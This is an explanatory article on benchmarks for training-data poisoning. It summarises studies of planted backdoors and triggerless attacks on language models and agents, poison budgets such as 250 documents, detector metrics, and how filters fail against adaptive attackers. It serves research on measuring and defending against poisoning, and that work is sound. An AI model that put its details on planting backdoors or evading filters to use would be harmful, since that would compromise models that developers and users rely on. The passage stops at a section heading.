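# Benchmarks for the security of AI training data and the validity of their scores

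## What these benchmarks measure

A training-data security benchmark tests how much damage an attacker can do to a machine-learning model by planting corrupted examples in its training data, and how well a defender can prevent or detect that damage. Developers train models on scraped web text, public datasets and material from outside vendors, in quantities too large to read through, and anyone who can add to or alter one of those sources has some chance of influencing the model. To measure that chance, researchers plant corrupted examples, train a model on the altered data and record what changed.

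### A small case

In one experiment in *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B, an openly downloadable language model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 planted ones. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to particular tasks. The ordinary examples covered 20 tasks, with 50 examples for each. Each planted example paired a normal request for a poem with a poem that mentioned years from a set list. The fine-tuned model then wrote poems for 500 new titles.

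Years from the list appeared in 91.5% of the new poems. The researchers also gave their poisoned models 500 prompts from 50 unrelated tasks. The planted words appeared in 0.16% of those answers, averaged over every version of the attack they ran on this model. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by 0.8 percentage points on average, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

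The 91.5% figure is the best result from sixteen versions of the attack. The versions differ in the kind of word the attacker plants (a year, an animal, a place, a name), whether it is one fixed word or any member of a category, and how often each planted example repeats it. The same model's average over all sixteen is 46.5%. For Mistral-7B, the best version reaches 57.1% and the average is 25.9%. Every version plants ten examples, so a report could correctly give the benchmark's result for ten examples as 91.5% or 26%, depending on the model and on whether it uses the best version or the average.

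### Data poisoning and its goals

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The victim model is the model that researchers train on the poisoned data to measure the effect, which in the case above is Qwen-3-8B. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Some papers use "poisoning" for both, although the two attacks give the attacker very different amounts of control.

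*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into three types by goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack causes errors on inputs the attacker has chosen. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of changing a speech recognition system's output when one particular person says one particular digit. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the best-known early demonstration, an image classifier misclassified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign only when the stop sign had a small yellow sticker on it.

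A backdoor therefore requires someone to put the trigger into an input after the model is in use. A triggerless attack changes behaviour on chosen inputs or tasks without any added trigger. The poem case is triggerless because an ordinary user sets it off with an ordinary request. Researchers disagree about where backdoors end and triggerless attacks begin. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) count as a backdoor an attack that makes a model speak badly of a certain public figure whenever that person comes up, with no special word in the prompt. They treat the person as the trigger. Sun and colleagues call similar attacks trigger-free. Anyone comparing "backdoor" figures between papers has to check what the attacker adds to the input.

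### Where poison can enter a language model

Developers train language models in stages, each with its own data and its own opening for attackers. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the open web. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists encyclopedia pages, social media and news sites among the places an attacker might write to, and cites work by Carlini and colleagues on web links whose content can change after a dataset's compilers have listed them. Instruction tuning comes later and uses far smaller sets of requests paired with good answers, often from public repositories. The survey also describes an experiment in which Wan and colleagues embedded a hidden trigger at this stage with as few as 100 planted examples. Developers use preference data, which records which of several answers people prefer, to make a model helpful and harmless. According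 to work the survey reviews, small amounts of poisoned data can also distort what the model learns to favour.

Their list also includes prompt injection and misleading examples inside a prompt. Neither changes the model's weights, so both fall outside training-data security. The same goes for documents planted in a database that a chatbot searches while it answers, although some of the most careful work on scoring detectors comes from that neighbouring field.

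A benchmark's designers begin by writing down a threat model, which states what they assume the attacker and defender know, control and want. In *PoisonForge* the attacker can only add examples, and has no access to the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. Hughes and colleagues mostly make assumptions about the defender, who has the finished model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model to compare against. The poison budget is how much data the attacker may plant, as a count or as a share of the training set. Ten examples among 1,000 is about 1%, while the same ten in a pre-training corpus of 100 million documents would be one in ten million.

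### Attack, model and defence

A benchmark score can describe an attack, a model or training recipe, or a defence. Researchers measure the strength of an attack by holding the model and recipe fixed and varying the poisoned data. They measure the vulnerability of a model or recipe by holding the poisoned data fixed and varying the model or recipe. They measure a defence by holding the data, model and recipe fixed and comparing results with and without the defence, which may filter the data before training, change the training itself, or inspect the finished model for signs of tampering. Every experiment involves an attack, a model and a recipe, so researchers can easily credit the result to the wrong one.

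*PoisonForge* normally trained its models only on the answers in the data, so the requests did not count towards the training error. When it counted the requests too, attack success fell substantially, even though the planted examples were the same. The 91.5% therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and a developer with a different recipe would get a different number from the same ten examples.

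Knowing that an attack works also seems to give a developer almost no information about whether routine filtering will remove its poisoned data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares three published collections of poisoned data, each with a demonstrated effect on models, with their clean counterparts under the filters that developers use to clean up training text. The share of poisoned items that survived filtering was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share of clean items that did.

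A filter's success also doesn't determine what the model will learn. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for mixed image-and-text data that removed an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 test corpora, along with 5.4% of the clean data. If an attacker plants 1,000 examples, removing 98.4% leaves 16. Whether 16 are enough depends on the attack and the model, so it can't be determined by measuring the filter alone. Ten were enough in the poem case, though that involved a much smaller dataset and a different kind of model. *TraceGuard* sensibly also trains victim models on the filtered data.

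Hughes and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored language models to test whether a defender can recover the planted trigger from the model alone, and they found no method that reliably surfaces every backdoor. Even a tool that did would not show how easily the next model picks one up. Hughes and colleagues also note that *PoisonForge* evaluates no defences, so its results don't show how many of its attacks a decent filter would have stopped.

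### The basic numbers

Most benchmarks report some subset of the measures below. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted | The planted word appears in 400 of 500 outputs: 80% |
| Spillover rate | Share of unrelated test cases in which the planted behaviour also appears | 1 of 500 unrelated answers: 0.2% |
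| Clean utility | The model's ordinary performance on inputs the attack does not target | 71% correct without poison, 70% with it: a loss of 1 point |
| Recall | Share of poisoned items that a detector flags | 9 of 10: 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags | 50 of 1,000: 5% |
| Operating point | The threshold a defender actually uses, with the recall and false-positive rate it gives | "Flag every score above 0.5": 90% recall at 5% false positives |
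| AUROC | Probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned item above a random clean one, whatever the threshold | 0.95: the right order in 95 of 100 random pairs |

Fendley and colleagues write ASR as an average over the test cases:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F\big(y_i, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the victim model, $x_i$ a test input, $y_i$ the correct answer, and $F$ a rule that gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The meaning of the score depends on $F$. For a targeted attack, $F$ counts only the answer the attacker wanted, while for an untargeted attack it counts any wrong answer, including mistakes a clean model would also make. If the clean model errs on 10% of the test, an untargeted success rate of 10% means that the attack did not raise the error rate. Some researchers also let $F$ take values between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. An ASR of 50% could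 then mean that half the outputs are extremely toxic or that all of them are moderately toxic.

This is why it is useful to have a matched clean control, a model trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. Hughes and colleagues train one for every configuration in their benchmark. Sun and colleagues instead compare clean utility with that of the original model, so their 0.8-point difference probably mixes the effect of the poison with the ordinary effect of fine-tuning. This hardly matters for a difference that small, but it would matter for a difference of five points.

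The detector measures can also mislead. With the table's 90% recall and 5% false positive rate, a detector run on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones flags 59 items. Only 9 of those are poisoned, so more than four in five of the discarded items were clean. If the training set contains no poison, recall is undefined. *GradSentry* (2026), which presents another filter for fine-tuning data, handles this case by reporting the share of clean items that the filter keeps.

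AUROC is popular because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't show how well a detector works at the threshold a defender uses. If a detector gives three clean items scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three poisoned items 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45, its AUROC is a perfect 1.0 because every poisoned item outranks every clean one. But a defender who flags only items scoring above 0.5 would miss all three poisoned items.

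A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most planted documents at the threshold it uses. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, studied filters for the documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering. When they altered the planted documents so that length no longer gave them away, their own detector kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of those documents at its set threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. Of the 21 published defence evaluations they surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold used.

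An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, because it shows that a detector separates planted text from clean text but ranks them in the wrong order. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests a filter that flags text a language model finds improbable. On one dataset its AUROC was 0.084 and its recall was zero at a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The planted text there was more predictable than the clean text, so in almost every pair the filter rated the clean text as more suspicious. Reversing the rule would give an AUROC of 0.916, but a defender would have to know in advance that the planted text would be more predictable.

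Researchers can also fool themselves when they choose a threshold. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which studies attacks on a retrieval system for building rules, warns that researchers who set thresholds after seeing the data tend to put them where the data already lie, and that almost any defense can look effective when there are enough configurations to choose from.

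These measures also don't show whether the attacker was trying to beat the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. When Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own detector this way, 97.7% of the planted documents got through. A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change if the attacker plants no more than a stated number of examples, so it doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker might try.

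### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is whether a score measures the quality that people take it to measure. Kumar and Sahaym's main finding is a failure of construct validity. In many of the test sets they examined, the planted documents contained a verbatim copy of the question under attack, because a widely used attack program assembles them that way. When they deleted only the copied question, 93% of the planted documents still reached the system's search results, so the attack was still a threat. But a published filter that had missed 19.1% of the planted documents now missed 76.3%. Much of the filter's good score had depended on the copied question, which was an artifact of how the test sets were built.

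Attack scores can fail in the same way. *PoisonForge* counts a success whenever the planted word appears in the output, regardless of how the poem uses it. This seems a fair proxy for a poem that keeps mentioning years, but it would be a poor one for an attack meant to shift a reader's opinion, since a name can appear in a text without persuading anyone.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Sun and colleagues chose creative-writing tasks because a planted word blends in there, but even on those tasks attack success fell from 34% when the target output was 100 words long to 12% at 1,000 words. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write long reports should therefore not expect the 34% rate, and the experiment did not measure a rate for multiple-choice answers. The construction-rules study acknowledges that its design can show whether outcomes change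 on the one system it tests, but not whether the effects transfer to other systems.

### Where the benchmarks came from

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks and defences, mostly for image classifiers, and had tested nearly all of them under conditions they chose themselves. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that "controlled comparisons are currently lacking" and asked for shared datasets and benchmarks. The revised version of their paper cites an early benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, by Schwarzschild and colleagues, but adds that many methods had never been tested on it.

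Researchers still criticize the lack of common evaluation standards, despite several attempts to provide them. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues called the field "fragmented" and asked for standard datasets, common metrics and reproducible protocols. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on language models that year and found few metrics that carried over from one task to another. In 2026 Sun and colleagues wrote that earlier studies of task-level poisoning each used their own tasks, models and evaluation protocol. Hughes and colleagues wrote that backdoor benchmarks remain limited in coverage, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still argued for comparing attacks under a common protocol.

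None of these works names a benchmark that the field accepts as its standard, and the newest ones mostly cite gaps in the others as their justification. Researchers therefore seem not to have settled on one. Research papers cannot establish whether a standards body has endorsed a benchmark or what official rules require of developers.

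## Setting the attacker's budget and the defender's knowledge

A benchmark's threat model specifies which stage of training the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows and may change, how much data the attacker may plant, and what the defender has to work with. Each of these choices, made before any model is trained, can make the same defence look strong or useless.

### What the attacker can reach and change

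A perfect filter on fine-tuning data stops every attack if the attacker can write only to that data. It doesn't stop an attacker who can write to the web text used in pre-training, because the model already carries the backdoor and the fine-tuning data is clean.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the second case. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Poison made up at most 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attacker can only add documents to the web text and does not know the model's architecture or the training recipe.

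The agent got 32 attempts at each prompt, and the attack counted as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once. When the trigger was ordinary text that appears in the victim's own requests, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. When the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker has to get into the agent's input, the rate after the last stage was 10.5%. A benchmark that allowed only rare strings would have made the same pipeline look far safer. The 32 attempts are also an assumption about the attacker. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%.

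It also matters who the attacker is. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the custom of poisoning 5% of the data or less to the assumption that the attacker is an outsider who must not alert the model's builder. A malicious builder can poison all the data, so a defence that works at 5% may not protect someone who downloads a model from a stranger. In *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for rating the risk of attacks on a particular system, the system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one specific threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. Poisoning benchmarks could usefully specify the attacker too.

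Some attackers can change labels and others can change only inputs. In data for a language model, the label is the answer paired with a request. Fendley and colleagues call an attack clean-label if a human reviewer would judge every altered item to be correctly labelled. Suppose an attacker plants 100 items among 10,000, and reviewers catch 95% of wrong labels. Five planted items survive if their labels are wrong, but all 100 survive if their labels are right, so the same review appears useless against a clean-label attack. Keeping the labels correct can also weaken the attack, because, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Homeopathic Learning*, a model can learn a correctly labelled image from its natural features and ignore the trigger.

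Fendley and colleagues also note that many papers on data poisoning assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack on it beforehand. That knowledge can greatly help the attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model's weights. To push the attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, the attacker needed 20 planted examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest. An attacker who plants 20 examples while expecting the high rate will probably fail if the developer uses the low one, and part of that failure will be wrongly attributed to the developer's other defences.

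### What the defender holds

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) scored the same kinds of defence under two assumptions about what the defender knows. Their attack makes a model tend to name a chosen country, religion or politician as its favourite after fine-tuning. The "basic" defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target, while the "oracle" defender knows both. For example, one defence flags items containing words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The basic defender uses a public dataset as the reference, and the oracle uses a clean version of the dataset under attack. No real developer would be in the oracle's position, because anyone who had the clean version would train on it.

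None of the data filters consistently stopped the attack, even with the oracle's knowledge. A filter that fails with full knowledge will very probably fail with less. Success would have been much less useful to a developer who didn't know the target. The oracle defences did stop reconstructions of two older attacks, so it is unlikely that the filters were just badly built.

Whether the defender knows the behaviour of concern may also explain why clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors and leaves others. Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the ASR to below 30%. For Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, the ASR fell almost to zero. In effect, this defender knew which behaviour to train against. The clean fine-tuning in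 Hu and colleagues' experiment did not target the planted command, and the backdoor survived nearly intact. The two experiments also used different attacks, models and amounts of poison, so the defender's knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Defenders also differ in their access to the data and the model. A developer has both the data and the weights, while a company that downloads a finished model has only the weights, like the defender in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark. A customer who uses the model over the internet has neither. One of the audits in *Phantom Transfer* supplies the opening words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and examines how the model continues. The researchers could run it only on models with open weights. A benchmark score for such an audit is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could detect.

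### A count instead of a percentage

Researchers who study poisoned pre-training data have usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption the attacker must write more as models grow. Souly and colleagues, of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether poisoning a larger model does take more text.

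The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be roughly the best use of computing power. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

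The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it during pre-training without first turning the model into an assistant. They compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

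The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one.

The table converts other budgets into amounts of text in the same 260-billion-token corpus. The Wikipedia figure is an estimate by Carlini and colleagues, cited in the paper, of how much of a common pre-training dataset an attacker could poison by manipulating Wikipedia. Applying the estimate here assumes that this corpus has a similar mix of sources to that dataset.

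| Budget | Share of corpus | Tokens | Documents of 1,680 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 0.00016% | 420,000 | 250 |
| Usual share in earlier pre-training work | 0.1% | 260 million | about 155,000 |
| Wikipedia estimate | 0.27% | 702 million | about 418,000 |
| Customary benchmark share | 1% | 2.6 billion | about 1.5 million |

A 1% budget is about 6,200 times as much text as the 250 documents, and the difference can change whether a defence appears to work. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would leave about 15,500 of them under the 1% budget, some 60 times the number that was enough in the experiment, so it would look hopeless. Against 250 documents, the same filter would leave two or three, far fewer than the 100 that failed, and would look excellent.

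Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in each case the ASR passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 planted examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest set and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. They also fitted a curve to these results:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the dataset size and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which moves the ASR towards 1. If $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, $\beta$ has to rise by only about five to keep the ASR the same. So "near-constant" is accurate for this curve, although the researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data and that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

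The order of the data mattered more than its quantity. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, followed by clean data, the attack success rate eventually fell to nearly zero. An attacker who can only add documents usually can't choose where in training they appear, so the poison was scattered at random in the main experiments.

Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a backdoor that survives realistic post-training. They tested a narrow set of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more poison. The largest model they pre-trained had 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 poisoned documents to a much larger model is extrapolation.

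Hu and colleagues' results suggest that complexity matters. Their smallest budget, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents contained. At that budget, their largest model produced the attacker's command at a rate above zero, but they used 100 million tokens to reach 92.7%.

### Larger models

A larger model may learn more from the same budget of poisoned examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They built one dataset for each of three situations. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful. In the first situation, a customer tries to strip the safeguards from a model through a company's fine-tuning service. In the second, a company accidentally collects politically lopsided news articles,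 so there is no attacker. In the third, an attacker posts material on the web to plant a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in a certain year.

Bowen and colleagues scored how harmful or biased each model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the model's score from before fine-tuning. Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias, but not for the backdoor ($p = 0.129$). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less. The researchers suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

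Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so 1% always meant 50 examples, and the results can't show whether the count or the share mattered. Hu and colleagues' comparison across model sizes has the same limitation, because every model read the same 100 billion tokens. Their success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. This is much clearer evidence of a size effect for backdoors than Bowen and colleagues had, though it comes from three sizes in one family.

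These findings fit with those of Souly and colleagues, who increased model size and clean data together. If larger models learn more readily from a few examples, that could offset a small amount of dilution from the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text help separate the two effects, because they changed the amount of clean data but not the model size. The attack worked about equally well in those runs too.

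Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their lowest share of poisoned data, 0.5%, may be orders of magnitude above what an attacker on the open web could achieve. But in their fine-tuning setup that share is only 25 examples, which doesn't seem excessive for a corrupt data supplier to insert.

### Replications and exceptions

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor made an agent take hidden actions, and a run counted as a success if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by share.

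This supports the count as the better unit, with two reservations. The clean data varied only fourfold, against a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, so it is a weaker test of dilution. The number of poisoned examples needed also differs widely, from between 50 and 90 for GPT-3.5-turbo to ten for the best attack on poem-writing in *PoisonForge*. "Near-constant" means only that the number changes little as clean data grows, so 250, or any other number, may not carry over to a new behaviour, model or recipe.

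Draganov and colleagues found the opposite pattern. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples shifted a model's opinions as much as one with twice as many of each, which kept the poisoned share at 40%. One possible reason is that this version of the attack has no trigger. The new opinion is meant to appear in ordinary conversation, so clean answers to ordinary requests may directly counteract it. Clean examples without a trigger don't counteract a backdoor in the same way. This explanation is a guess, and the datasets were small, but the result is a good reason not to apply findings about backdoors to triggerless attacks.

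Clean data can make an attack stronger. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on those lists. Each list was a reply to a request that mentioned a particular name, and none contained any German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists of numbers for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72.0% of general questions that mentioned the name and to none that did not. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

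Their explanation is that the poisoned data on its own is ambiguous. The task (listing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, and the model finds it easier to link the German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They express this in a simple model of how much of the behaviour the trained system shows:

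$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent training's tendency to keep the model close to its original state, and the researchers use the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to $1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015)$, or 76%. Adding 100,000 unrelated ones instead leaves it at 3%, because $q$ is 0. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the constants were free choices, so the match is weak evidence for the explanation. The formula also doesn't explain why, in some runs, enough poisoned examples worked with no clean data.

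The experiment still shows a problem with stating a budget as a single number. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all of it was. A benchmark that tested only the fully poisoned version would score the dataset as harmless. A developer who checks each supplier's data separately could make the same mistake, because the 5,000 lists have no effect until they are mixed with the other suppliers' clean data. Clarke and colleagues used small models, mostly fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights, and they have not tested pre-training.

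### What a percentage leaves out

A reader can't tell from a budget of 1% whether the attacker planted 50 examples or a million documents. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 1% means 100 planted samples on one task, 133 on another and 200 on a third, because the tasks have different amounts of training data. One group of attack scenarios stayed below 8% ASR on the first task even at 2%, which is 200 samples, but reached between 56% and over 92% on the third task with the same number of samples. Knowing both the percentage and the count would not be enough to predict the result, because the task also matters, but without the count a reader couldn't see that the tasks differ at equal counts.

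The percentage also leaves out how many times a model sees each planted example. Bowen and colleagues trained for five passes, so 25 planted examples produced 125 exposures. Souly and colleagues used a single pass in their main fine-tuning experiments, so the same number of planted examples is a smaller budget there.

The percentage of poisoned data also doesn't measure how hard the poison is to place. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for around $60. The attacker would plant those 40,000 or so items through web links whose content can change. Poisoning the same share of a dataset that a company writes in-house could require a corrupt employee, and a dollar price would be a poor measure of that difficulty.

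For one kind of damage, a percentage is the natural unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the loss of general quality instead of backdoors. They compared each poisoned model with a matched clean control and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, which they write as $\Delta$. It approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

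$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They prove that the exponent $a$ would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the share of poison around a well-defined best solution. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. In one regime of a simplified model that they solve exactly, the exponent is below 1, so halving the poison removes less than half of the damage. If $a$ were 0.5, for instance, 71% of the damage would remain. Both $C$ and $a$ also changed with model size and training length, so a developer could not infer the damage at 1% on a larger model from the damage measured at 1% on a small one.

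## Building the poisoned data

Two benchmarks with the same poison budget can still give different estimates of how dangerous an attack is, because one allows cruder poisoned items, easier targets or a more convenient mix of clean data. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) showed how much this matters for image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. They rebuilt four published attacks in settings close to those of the original papers, where the attacks succeeded 92%, 88%, 86% and 69% of the time. They then ran the same attacks under common rules, on a standard collection of small images, with the attacker knowing the weights of the network the victim builds on. The success rates were 22%, 33%, 5% and 10%. Some of the drop came from changes to the training recipe and some from changes to the poisoned data.

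### A limit on how far an item may change

The researchers who designed the four attacks described the resulting images as natural-looking and correctly labelled, but some were obviously altered. One attack made a cat unrecognisable, and another obscured an aeroplane with noise. The researchers also set different limits on how much an image could change, and one attack had no firm limit.

Schwarzschild and colleagues gave every attack the same limit. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. No number in a poisoned image $x_p$ may differ by more than 8 from the same number in the natural image $x_b$ that it started from:

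$$\max_i \left| x_{p,i} - x_{b,i} \right| \le 8$$

One original paper had allowed pixel values to change by up to 25.5, a tenth of the full range. With the limit set at 8, all four attacks succeeded less often. Without a common limit, an attacker can score higher just by distorting the images more, even though a reviewer would then be more likely to reject them.

Backdoor triggers also need a size limit, because larger patches generally work better. One original paper used a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and another used 8 by 8, which covers about seven times the area. The benchmark fixes the patch at 5 by 5.

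Text has no equivalent of the pixel limit, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a full paraphrase can preserve it. Sun and colleagues asked a second language model to rate how naturally each generated poem used the planted word. This is a reasonable substitute, but its reliability depends on the model doing the rating.

### Random targets from a fixed seed

Some targets are much easier to attack than others. One of the four attacks had been tested mostly on making a classifier mistake aeroplanes for frogs, and another only on ships and frogs. When Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the pairs of classes at random, the success rates changed greatly.

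The original experiments were also small, with 30 trials in one paper, 50 in another and ten in a third. The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured over $N$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If one attack succeeds in 4 of 10 trials and another in 6 of 10, the gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 22 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 trials each, the standard error falls to about 7 points, and the same gap would be fairly convincing. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most tests, which they call a compromise because each trial requires training another classifier.

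Some benchmarks draw their targets with a fixed seed, a starting number that makes a random draw repeatable. Every attack therefore faces the same targets, and nobody can choose the easy ones. But a public seed also lets researchers tune their attacks to those targets over the years, so an occasional fresh draw would be a useful check.

Language-model benchmarks also need repeated draws. Sun and colleagues rebuilt their data with three seeds for three of their models. The ranking of the attack versions stayed the same, but the success rates had standard deviations of up to 7 percentage points across seeds. A five-point gap between two models measured with one seed is therefore weak evidence that one is more vulnerable than the other.

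A target can also be too specific, as in several of the attacks, which aim at one exact image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right, the success rate of one attack dropped to 7%. A benchmark that tests only the exact image will overstate the danger to systems such as a camera that sees the same car from a new angle.

### Clean counterparts and clean controls

For most of their backdoors, Hughes and colleagues put each poisoned request into the training data a second time, without the trigger and with a normal answer. They also added unrelated requests with normal answers to preserve the model's general ability.

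Without these counterparts, the model may learn the bad behaviour for every request of that kind. If a model answers 90% of harmful requests when the trigger is present and 85% when it is absent, the trigger adds only five percentage points, even though an ASR of 90% would look like a strong backdoor. Hughes and colleagues therefore measure ASR both with and without the trigger.

Clean counterparts also matter for testing filters. If all the poisoned items are harmful requests and all the clean ones are recipes and homework questions, a filter can get a perfect score by flagging harmful requests. When the clean data contains the same requests, the filter has to detect something about the poison itself.

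Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen poison, so a benchmark that supplies clean counterparts may make an attack look stronger than it would be in a dataset without them. An attacker could plant the counterparts as well, but then they should count towards the budget. Hughes and colleagues count only the triggered items in their shares of 1%, 5% and 10%. If an attacker has to write one counterpart for each triggered item, an attack with 100 triggered items requires planting 200 examples.

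Hughes and colleagues train the matched clean control on the same counterparts and unrelated requests, but leave out the poisoned items. A matched control is harder to build for a triggerless attack. One of the planted words in *PoisonForge* is "birds", which an unpoisoned model will sometimes use in a poem. If a clean control used the word in 10% of its poems, the poison would account for 30 points of a measured ASR of 40%. Deleting the ten poisoned poems would produce a control that had never trained on poems. Replacing them with ten clean poems seems better, because the two models would then differ only in what the attacker planted.

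### Separate data for training and testing

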